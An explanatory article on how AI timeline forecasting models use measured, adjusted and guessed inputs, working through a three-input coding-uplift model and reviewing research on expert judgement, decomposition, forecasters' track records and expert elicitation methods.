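# Guessed inputs in AI forecasting models: when expert judgement helps and how to disclose it

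## Sorting a model's inputs into measured, adjusted and guessed

An AI forecasting model is a set of equations that uses numbers about the present to predict something about the future of AI, such as the year in which AI will do all of a company's programming or the chance of a catastrophe before 2040. Forecasters build such models because these events have never happened, so there are no past cases to count. Some inputs come from experiments, benchmarks or company accounts. Others come from the model builder's judgement, because nobody has measured the quantity. The result looks equally exact either way, so readers who want to know how far to trust the forecast have to find out where each input came from.

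### Inputs, ranges and structure

An input, which many authors call a parameter, is a number that the user of a model must supply to get a forecast. Modellers usually give each input a central value, which is their best estimate, and a range of values they find plausible. The central value is usually the median of the range, so the modeller thinks the true value is equally likely to lie above or below it.

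The equations that connect the inputs to the forecast make up the model structure, and they also involve choices. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, maintains the AI Futures Model, which has 33 inputs. METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, describes a simpler related model with eight inputs in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a default ceiling of 105%, so that the curve crosses 100% on a definite date. In METR's model, the automated share of AI research and development (AI R&D) approaches 100%, but the equations prevent it from reaching 100% whatever the inputs.

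Once the inputs have ranges, a single calculation using their central values leaves out most of what the modeller believes. Forecasters usually run a Monte Carlo simulation instead. A computer draws a random value from each input's range, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this a thousand times. The forecaster then sorts the dates. The middle one is the median forecast, and the 50th and 950th bound a 90% range.

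Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, describes an early example in a review of older forecasts. The model estimated when engineers could run a copy of a human brain in software. Each run drew a date for each necessary part, such as fast enough computers and good enough brain scanners, and took the latest date, since every part has to be ready. Epoch AI notes that the author's probability distributions for the dates were "very subjective". METR's eight-input model applies the same method to current quantities. Each input has a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls in a straight line to the highest. The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032. METR describes the assumptions behind the inputs as "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking around. Running the model more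 times would make its results more precise, but would not make those guesses more accurate.

### Four kinds of provenance

It helps to sort a model's inputs by provenance, or where they came from, into four kinds: measured, fitted to data, adjusted from data by judgement, and guessed.

An input is measured when somebody observed the quantity itself. In the pilot behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a piece of AI training code run faster. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. A modeller could use that number as it stands for the gain from one model to the next, but not for the gain over working with no AI, because everyone in the pilot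 had an AI.

A fitted input comes from drawing a line through data. The best-known one in AI forecasting is the doubling time of the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's original fit had the horizon doubling every 7 months, or growing about 3.3x a year. A fit to models from 2024 onwards has it doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing 10x a year, according to the analysis *METR Time Horizons*. Both doubling times come from data, but they differ by a factor of two because the fits include different models, and choosing which models to include is a judgement.

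An adjusted input is a measured value that the modeller has changed by judgement. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast, uses an adjusted growth rate for the revenue of the leading AI company. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown 10x a year for several years. The forecasters expected a slowdown soon, so they used their judgement to lower the rate to between 5x and 7x.

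A guessed input has a central value that rests mainly on somebody's judgement. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Earlier versions of its model required a value for the time horizon such an AI would have. The group had to guess this value because there was no Automated Coder to measure, and it has since doubted whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

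In practice the line between adjusted and guessed inputs is blurry. One workable test is whether a usable number remains when the judgement is removed. Revenue growth counts as adjusted because the 10x figure remains, but nothing remains for the time horizon of an Automated Coder, so that input is a guess.

### The three-input model

Time horizon served the AI Futures Project badly enough that by August 2026 the group preferred another quantity, coding uplift. This is the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers, here the engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 2x means that they work twice as fast as they would without AI, and 1x means that AI makes no difference. Before turning to their full model, Lifland and colleagues set out a small one with three inputs:

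- U, the coding uplift now
- D, the doubling time of (uplift − 1), in months
- A, the uplift at which coding counts as automated

The structure is a single assumption: (uplift − 1) grows exponentially, so it doubles every D months. The subtraction is there because an uplift of 1x means no help at all, and (uplift − 1) is therefore the part of the engineers' speed that AI adds. After t months that part equals (U − 1) × 2^(t/D). Setting it equal to A − 1 and solving for t gives the forecast:

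Months until an Automated Coder = D × log₂((A − 1)/(U − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three forecasters, chose central values of U = 2, D = 5 months and A = 20. AI's contribution then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

Kokotajlo's own median forecast for an Automated Coder was earlier, at November 2027. He took the result of the full AI Futures Model, which combined forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizon, and moved it one month sooner by judgement. When a forecaster changes a model's output in this way, the result is an adjusted forecast, which forecasters often label "all things considered". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, has since replaced the group's August forecasts. The small model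 is still a good example because anyone can recompute it by hand and its authors explained where its numbers came from.

The full model differs from the small one mainly in what drives progress. It measures AI capability in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the growth in effective compute between two AI models as how much more computation than the older one used a team would have needed to match the newer one with the older one's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. If the newer model used twice the computation, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold. In the full model this growth can speed up or slow down as computing budgets, staff numbers and automation change. The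 small model leaves all of this out and extends the uplift trend over calendar time. Its developers report that the results are similar.

### Where the three numbers came from

For U, Kokotajlo had three main figures, and the highest was almost four times the lowest.

The low end comes from an experiment in which METR (2026) paid 57 experienced open-source developers to work on more than 800 tasks of their own choosing, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. With AI, newly recruited developers took 4% less time, and ten developers who had taken part in an earlier study took 18% less. These savings correspond to uplifts of 1.04x (1/0.96) and 1.2x (1/0.82), though both confidence intervals include no speed-up. METR thought the estimates were too low because the keenest users of AI had dropped out of the sample. Some developers refused to take part if it meant working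 without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. Kokotajlo therefore treated 1.04x as something like a lower bound. The population was also wrong for his purpose, since U concerns engineers inside AI companies.

The high end comes from a staff survey. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies the model), Anthropic stated that technical staff had estimated their productivity with the model relative to no AI help. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of around 4x. The question covered productivity in general, not only coding. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted the figure. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put the speed-up closer to 1.5x, and complained that almost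 nothing was public about how the company had run the survey. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

Greenblatt also supplied the middle figure, a private estimate of 1.7x for AI R&D labour as a whole. His published guesses, made with low confidence, were about 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering. Kokotajlo assumed the uplift for coding alone would be somewhat higher than 1.7x and settled on 2x.

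So the evidence narrows the range for U but doesn't settle its value. Lifland and colleagues published no weights for the three figures, and another forecaster could have defended 1.5x or 3x from the same evidence. In July, METR (2026) had estimated higher values from the volume of code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI multiplies their code output by eight, a standard economic production function gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8x. Variants of the calculation give 2.3x to 2.9x. METR warned that the eightfold increase may overstate AI's contribution, because AI's code may be wordier than a person's.

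D's starting value looks more like a measurement. Anthropic's staff surveys put coding uplift at 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x in April 2026. Subtracting the baseline of 1 gives AI's contribution, which rose from 0.25 to 3. That is a factor of 12, or about 3.6 doublings in seven months, so the doubling time is about 2 months. The forecasters then lengthened this estimate twice.

The forecasters first adjusted for the unusual strength of Mythos Preview. It scored above the long-run trend of Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, so they treated it as if it had arrived when the trend would have reached its score. This raised the doubling time to about 3.5 months. The trend line is uncertain here because Anthropic reported large error bars on the model's score. Kokotajlo then raised the doubling time to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose subjective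 sense was that uplift was doubling more slowly. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the formula would give about 15 months instead of 21.

The AI Futures Project disclosed a further weakness of the surveys in a footnote. The 1.25x was the median answer of employees selected for being among the top 30 users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x was a geometric mean from the later survey. Part of the apparent growth may therefore come from the changes in sample and type of average. Kokotajlo defended the trend by arguing that employees probably exaggerate, but that steady exaggeration would not create growth. This is a fair point, but it does not account for a change in who answered.

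Nobody has observed A. The forecasters started from 32x, the median uplift at which the full AI Futures Model reaches an Automated Coder. That figure is an output of the full model, calculated from its equations and inputs, some of which are tied to present-day data and some guessed. The forecasters lowered it to 20x because the full model leaves out the possibility that the company uses AI even for some coding tasks that people do more efficiently. They explained why the figure should be lower but gave no calculation for the size of the reduction.

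A reader who commented on the forecast raised a more basic objection, asking why any speed-up of human programmers, however large, should show that a company could do without them. In METR's simpler model, the speed-up equals 1/(1 − the automated share of the work), so a 20x uplift still leaves 5% of the work to people. The full model eliminates the remaining human share through its curve for automated coding, which has a ceiling above 100%. The three-input model uses 20x as a proxy for the point at which a company could do without programmers.

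D is an adjusted input because removing the judgement, in this case deference to colleagues, still leaves a value of 3.5 months. A is a guessed input, though a model with some data in it supplied the first draft. U falls between them. Without Kokotajlo's judgement, U would have a range from 1.04x to 4x but no central value, so it is closer to a guess than its list of sources suggests.

### Why AI forecasting has so many guessed inputs

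Every model of this kind has the same problem as A. The milestone is in the future, so forecasters cannot observe the threshold that marks it and have to guess it to make a forecast.

Even present-day quantities can be hard to measure, because many lack an agreed definition. Greenblatt lists several things that "productivity uplift" of X could mean, including that a company values its AI tools as much as having all its staff work X times faster, that it values them as much as having X times as many staff, or that last week's work would have taken X times as long without AI. He considers a 4x uplift in the first sense far more valuable than a 4x uplift in the second, since extra people cannot replace faster ones. A survey that does not specify the sense collects a mixture of them. Effective compute has a similar problem, because "the same performance" depends on the test used. Kinniment, Shetty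 and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter most for speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure.

AI companies have the best data and commercial reasons to keep it private. METR wrote that internal Anthropic data could at least partly settle its doubts about code volume. Later in 2026, METR got extensive access to the company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR added that even the redacted evidence often allowed several plausible readings.

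## Deciding whether to guess an input, leave it out or forecast the result directly

A modeller who cannot get data on something that affects the forecast has four options:

- guess the input and give it a range
- drop the factor from the model
- use a proxy, which is a measured quantity that tends to move with the missing one
- skip the model and guess the answer itself, such as the date of an Automated Coder

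Every option involves judgement. They differ in where the judgement goes and in how easily readers can see it.

### Dropping a factor is also a guess

A modeller who leaves out a factor to avoid inventing a number still assumes a value for its effect. If the factor has had no effect so far, the assumed effect is zero. If it already has an effect, that effect is part of the trend the modeller extends, so the forecast continues it at its present rate.

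The three-input model from August 2026 has no input for AI speeding up AI research, which would shorten the doubling time D, or for a shortage of computing power, which would lengthen it. If each doubling of AI's contribution took 10% less time than the one before, the 4.25 doublings would take about 18 months instead of 21. If each took 10% more time, they would take about 25 months. Keeping D constant means choosing 0%, which is a guess that the two effects balance. It may be a good guess, and the full AI Futures Model gives similar results, though it contains guesses of its own.

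The December 2025 version of that full model had no input for training data, which amounted to assuming that data would improve in step with algorithms. Lifland suspected that a shortage of data would slow progress a little. He adjusted for this in his final forecast, moving his median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, a change that also allowed for mistakes in the model.

Leaving an input out can still be the right choice. An input that barely changes the forecast wastes readers' attention, and forecasters dispute how far a model should include effects that nobody has data on. But the modeller should write down the value that the omission implies, for example "AI's effect on research speed stays at its August 2026 level", so that readers can disagree with it.

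### Moving the guess to a proxy or to the answer

A modeller who uses a proxy still has to guess how the measured quantity relates to the missing one, so a proxy is an improvement only if that relationship is easier to guess than the missing quantity. Revenue is much easier to measure than capability, but a forecaster who extends a revenue trend has to guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. The AI Futures Project similarly had to guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would have.

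Forecasting the result directly, without a model, puts all the judgement into one number. The forecaster can then use knowledge that is hard to write as an equation, but readers cannot tell which part of the reasoning they disagree with. Surveys work this way when they ask AI researchers for the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the median date moved from 2061 in a survey reported in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. The review leaves open whether researchers had learned from recent progress or had kept to an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away.

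Choosing between these options depends on how good people's intuition is about the particular number, and psychologists have studied that for decades.

### When an expert's intuition deserves weight

Daniel Kahneman had long studied where intuition fails when he worked with Gary Klein, who had long studied experts whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when to trust professionals but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, with reliable signs of what will happen next, and long practice with quick, clear feedback.

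Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Long-range political forecasters don't meet them. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's study of such forecasts, in which highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this result to the task rather than the experts, because large historical developments are too complex to predict.

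Asking experts how sure they feel is not a reliable way to judge their guesses. People cannot tell by feeling whether an intuition is skilled, lucky or mistaken, and their confidence often depends on how consistent the information is rather than on its quality. Skill in one task also may not extend to another. A financial analyst may judge a firm's commercial prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company may know exactly which tasks AI tools can handle this month but have no special insight into when the company could do without engineers.

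By these standards, the three inputs deserve different treatment. A forecaster can compare a guess at D with each new staff survey, which gives some feedback. Feedback on U, the current coding uplift, is worse than it looks, because engineers who use AI every day rarely find out how long the same task would have taken without it. Forecasters will get no feedback on A, the uplift at which coding counts as automated, until the milestone arrives.

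Judgement does better when it starts from data. Armstrong and Collopy, in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, reviewed 47 studies and found that combining judgement with statistical methods generally improved accuracy when the experts knew the subject and the data had a significant trend. This supports Kokotajlo's approach of setting D by adjusting a survey trend.

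Kahneman and Klein also describe a review of 136 studies that compared professionals' judgement with mechanical rules, mostly in psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Much of the rules' advantage came from consistency, since a formula always gives the same answer to the same case. But a modeller needs many similar past cases with known outcomes to build such a rule, and nobody has those for Automated Coders.

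### What rough weights can and cannot do

A modeller without past cases may still know which variables matter and in which direction. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that this can be enough to make useful predictions. In one comparison, he tried to predict faculty ratings of 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon from three facts known at admission: exam score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity. The admissions committee's judgements correlated at 0.19 with the later ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, although only 23 students had usable committee scores. A regression, which finds the best weights for a sample, reached 0.38 on students outside that sample. Weighting the three facts equally gave a correlation of 0.48.

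Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, also tried random weights, fixing only whether each variable counted for or against. They built 10,000 random models for each of five prediction problems. These are the correlations with the true outcome:

| What people tried to predict | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
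| First-year grades at Illinois (judges: Illinois students) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades at Illinois (judges: Oregon students) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Equal weights beat the judges every time, and beat regression in three of the four problems that had a regression result. Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at picking variables but bad at combining them, and that the exact weights hardly matter. For example, even if X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

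This does not carry over to growth models used in AI forecasting, so even a model with the right inputs needs more than rough guesses for their values.

One reason is that Dawes scored predictions by their correlation with the outcomes, which stays the same even if every prediction is ten times too high. That suits an admissions committee, which only needs to rank applicants, but a forecaster of AI timelines needs a date. The other reason is that Dawes's models add their terms, so errors partly cancel, while errors in a growth model compound.

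### Errors that cancel and errors that compound

If a total is the sum of ten equal terms, each with an independent error of 30%, some terms will be too high and others too low. These errors partly cancel, so the typical error of the total is 30%/√10, or about 9.5%.

Suppose a quantity grows by 40% a year, but a modeller guesses 30%. After 20 years the quantity has grown about 837-fold (1.4²⁰), while the model predicts about 190-fold (1.3²⁰). The guess was off by only ten percentage points, but the forecast is too low by a factor of 4.4 because the error compounds every year.

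Differences in the assumed growth rate affect AI forecasts much sooner than forecasts of slower growth. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 210 days historically and 135 days during 2025. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 11 and the faster one by 42. The three-input model is similarly sensitive to D. With D at 5 months, coding uplift reaches about 19x after 21 months. With D at 3.5 months, Kokotajlo's figure before his last adjustment, it reaches 65x.

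Errors in the same direction do not cancel in a sum. If one optimistic person guesses all ten terms 30% too high, the total is also 30% too high. The error grows much larger when the guesses are multiplied, because ten factors that are each 30% too high give a result 13.8 times the true value. If each factor were still wrong by a factor of 1.3, but independently too high or too low, the result would typically be off by a factor of about 2.3.

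This matters for the three-input model because one attitude can affect every input. A forecaster who tends to expect fast progress may put U too high, D too short and A too low, and all three errors make the forecast date earlier. Changing U from 2 to 2.2, D from 5 months to 4 and A from 20 to 16 shortens the forecast from 21 months to about 15, though none of these changes would look unreasonable by itself.

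Dawes's result is still useful when a modeller adds inputs together, for example when averaging several forecasts of the same date. Dawes reports that regression may need 15 or 20 observations per variable before its weights beat equal ones, and nobody has that many past milestones of this kind. So equal weights are probably about as good as carefully chosen ones here, provided the forecasts don't all share the same bias.

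### When splitting a question helps

Building a model means splitting one hard question into several hopefully easier ones. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested 151 people and found evidence that this helps, especially on problems they knew little about. Later work found that it helps in fewer cases than the 1975 study suggested.

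In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) randomly assigned 280 people, recruited through advertisements in a University of Oregon newspaper, to two groups. One group estimated quantities directly, while the other estimated parts of the same quantities, which were then combined, mainly by multiplication. The researchers scored each answer by how many times too high or too low it was, so a perfect score was 1.

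Splitting helped with five of the six very large quantities. The typical error for the number of car accidents a year in the United States fell from a factor of 93 to 1.9, and for the world's wheat harvest in bushels it fell from 46 to 7. Splitting often made estimates of smaller numbers worse. The typical error for the number of Argentines who immigrate to the United States each year rose from a factor of 4.9 to 47, and for bank failures it rose from 10 to 20.

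The immigration question went wrong because its parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. People's estimates of each part varied as widely as their direct estimates of the answer. One part was the population of the United States, and the median estimate was wrong by a factor of almost two. A modeller would look that number up, which is a good reason to split a question when some of its parts are known.

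MacGregor and Armstrong advise comparing how much people's estimates vary for the parts, the recombined answer and the direct answer. They recommend using the direct answer if people agree more closely on it. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later chapter on the method, adds that forecasters can split the same question in several ways and reconcile the results.

Splitting the question into parts did little to reduce overconfidence. People who answered directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 11% were. Those who estimated the parts expected 33% of their answers to be that close, and 9% were.

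MacGregor and Armstrong's rule of thumb, to split a question when its answer has seven digits or more, would count against the three-input model, whose answer is 21 months. But the number of digits depends on the unit, a weakness they acknowledge, and comparing spreads is a better test. U and D probably pass it because forecasters can start from surveys and experiments. A may well fail, because forecasters may disagree about it so much that their answers, converted into months, vary as widely as their direct guesses at the date. In that case, including A would not make the question easier. The model would still show where forecasters disagree, which has some value, but there would be little reason to expect a more accurate date.

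### Whose intuition about AI has done well recently

Research on students and wheat harvests offers limited evidence about AI forecasts, but some of those forecasts can now be checked directly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts by several groups, and his own, against AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and in Todd's view just slightly.

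Some of the misses were large. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

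In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the new trend and the old one. The new trend continued, and he traces many of his errors to that choice. He used judgement to choose a trend, much as a modeller does to set D.

Older forecasts show the same pattern. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI later made on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Both groups expected far more progress in capturing carbon dioxide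 from the air than took place, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no sign that the median beat the rule either. Many of the questions suited the rule because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Still, a modeller needs a good reason to prefer a personal guess to an available trend.

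Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results, and most of the medians were close. Respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath, and AI scored 40.7%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median was 20 points too low. They were forecasting only about a year ahead, and fresh data mattered a great deal. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, scored 24% on FrontierMath. That was already above the median that earlier respondents gave for the end of 2025, and later respondents gave much higher numbers.

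Raising every guess because of this record would also be a mistake. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published an analysis of an earlier tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

How accurate company leaders' forecasts look depends on how one scores them. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted for six months' time happened in six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists only one success among the five prominent forecasts it had settled by September. The failures include predictions that AI would write 90% of code, and be smarter than any human, by the end of 2025. The ledger counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a miss, while Todd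 counts it as slightly optimistic. The ledger's sample is also very small, the site picks the loudest forecasts, and one of the failures, Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists, did not come from a company leader.

*AI 2027* also overestimated progress, but not by a wide margin. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July. The scenario underestimated revenue, however. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

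Recent experience gives some support to guesses about growth rates, especially from people who follow the field closely and start from the latest trend, but almost none to guesses like A. Most outcomes so far concern benchmarks, revenue and other things that people can count within a few years, and none concerns the point at which a company could do without programmers. A good short-term record also doesn't show whom to trust on long-range questions. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about risks by 2100.

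### A rule for choosing

For each quantity without data, a modeller can take the options in this order:

1. Try the lowest and highest plausible values. If neither changes the forecast enough to matter, drop the factor and state the value that dropping it implies.
2. If it does matter, look for a measured proxy. Use it if the link between the two is easier to guess than the quantity itself, and list the link as a guessed input.
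3. If there is no good proxy, guess the input, provided that informed people disagree less about it than about the final answer. Start from a trend where one exists. Take most care over growth rates, and have different people guess different inputs so that one person's optimism does not affect them all.
4. If the input is as hard to guess as the answer, forecast the answer directly. Use the median of several people's forecasts, and show next to it what the current trend would give.

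## Getting ranges from experts and testing the experts

A modeller who decides to guess an input needs a range as well as a central value, and preferably ranges from several people. Experts usually give ranges that are too narrow. Researchers in nuclear safety, ecology and climate science have developed set procedures for questioning experts better, called elicitation, and a way to test whether an expert's ranges can be trusted.

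### An elicitation step by step

Most procedures share the same basic steps. The example here is D, the doubling time of AI's contribution to coding speed.

1. Define the quantity so that somebody could measure it, at least in principle. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, recommend describing a thought experiment. For D, an AI company could take AI tools away from a random half of its engineers for one week a month, calculate the uplift each time, and count the months until (uplift − 1) has doubled.
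2. Give every expert the same evidence. For D this would include Anthropic's two staff surveys and the change in who answered them. Try the questions on one or two outsiders first to catch ambiguous wording.
3. Ask for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, and only then the best estimate. Finally, ask how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the two extremes.
4. Collect the answers privately, with reasons, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person.
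5. Show the group all the answers and discuss why they differ.
6. Let each expert revise their answers in private.
7. Fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers.
8. Show the experts what their distributions imply, and let them change their answers.

The order of questions in step 3 matters. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, report that experts are less overconfident when asked this four-part question than when asked directly for fixed percentiles.

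Suppose an expert gives a low of 4 months for D, a high of 6.25 and a best estimate of 5, and is 70% confident that D lies in that range. If the other 30% is split evenly above and below it, 4 and 6.25 are the expert's 15th and 85th percentiles. A lognormal distribution (explained below) through those points has a 90% range of about 3.5 to 7.1 months. In step 8 the modeller can point out that this leaves only a 5% chance of a doubling time below 3.5 months, Kokotajlo's own figure before his last adjustment. An expert who finds that too confident can widen the range.

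Step 1 is harder than it looks. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, ran a two-hour workshop on how much AI would help a criminal group create malware. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven experts answered every question. The researchers threw out two people's answers because conversations after the workshop confirmed that both had misread the question.

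### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Three well-known procedures differ in how experts exchange views. In Delphi, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, a facilitator sends the experts an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons. The experts then revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator leads a live discussion and guides the group towards a distribution that they all accept (Gosling, 2018). IDEA ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate") has one discussion between two rounds of private answers, and the experts don't have to agree at the end.

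| | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| How experts interact | Through anonymous written summaries | In a guided group discussion | In one discussion between two private rounds |
| How the modeller gets one distribution | Answers converge, or the modeller averages them | The group agrees on it | The modeller averages the final private answers |
| Main practical demand | Months of coordination | A capable facilitator | Two sets of answers from every expert |

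Lorenz and Fritz (2026) say in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, which is a long time in AI. SHELF has free templates and software, which its developers last updated in April 2026. Its website suggests that even an untrained facilitator can run a competent elicitation by following the documentation carefully.

IDEA is probably the best default for AI forecasting because it preserves disagreement, which a forced consensus would hide. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, also warn that methods based on group interaction can fail to overcome bad group dynamics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey that repeatedly asks experts for forecasts about AI. About half of the total variation in these forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own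 uncertainty. A modeller therefore misses about half of the uncertainty by collecting only best guesses, and the other half by asking only one expert.

Hemming and colleagues report that expert panels typically benefit from having 5 to 12 members, and that each further member adds less.

### Choosing the shape of the distribution

An expert gives three or four numbers, but a Monte Carlo simulation needs a full distribution, so the modeller has to choose its shape. That choice can change the forecast, and modellers often don't tell readers about it.

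The normal distribution, or bell curve, is a poor choice for D because it allows negative values, which are impossible. If the median is 5 months and the 90% range is 2.5 to 10, a bell curve with that median and a 90% range of the same width would make D negative in about 1.4% of runs. A lognormal distribution allows only positive values, and it makes doubling the median as likely as halving it.

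Even a lognormal distribution fails for U, the current coding uplift, if the modeller applies it to U itself. With a median of 2 and a 90% range of 1.2 to 3.3, about 1.3% of draws fall below 1. For those draws, the formula requires the logarithm of a negative number, so the run has no answer. Applying the distribution to (U − 1) avoids this but assumes that AI is helping at least a little.

Asking an expert for a "best estimate" of A, the uplift at which coding counts as automated, is risky because the most likely value can be far from the median. Suppose an expert says that A is at least 5, at most 100 and most likely 20. A triangular distribution with those numbers peaks at 20, but its median is about 38 because most of the probability lies to the right of the peak. With U and D at their central values, using that median instead of 20 changes the forecast from 21 months to 26. A PERT distribution,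 a smooth curve with more of its weight near the peak, has a median of about 28 for the same three numbers and gives a forecast of about 24 months.

SaferAI uses PERT for quantities such as the number of attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that experts asked for a best estimate tend to give the most likely value, not the median or the mean. A modeller who wants the median should ask for it in plain words: "What value is the truth equally likely to be above or below?"

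### Inputs that move together

A simulation that draws each input separately assumes that the inputs are independent. Most current AI risk models make this assumption with little justification, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). One reason is that accounting for correlations takes a lot of work. The number of pairs that might be correlated rises from 10 in a model with five inputs to 45 in a model with ten.

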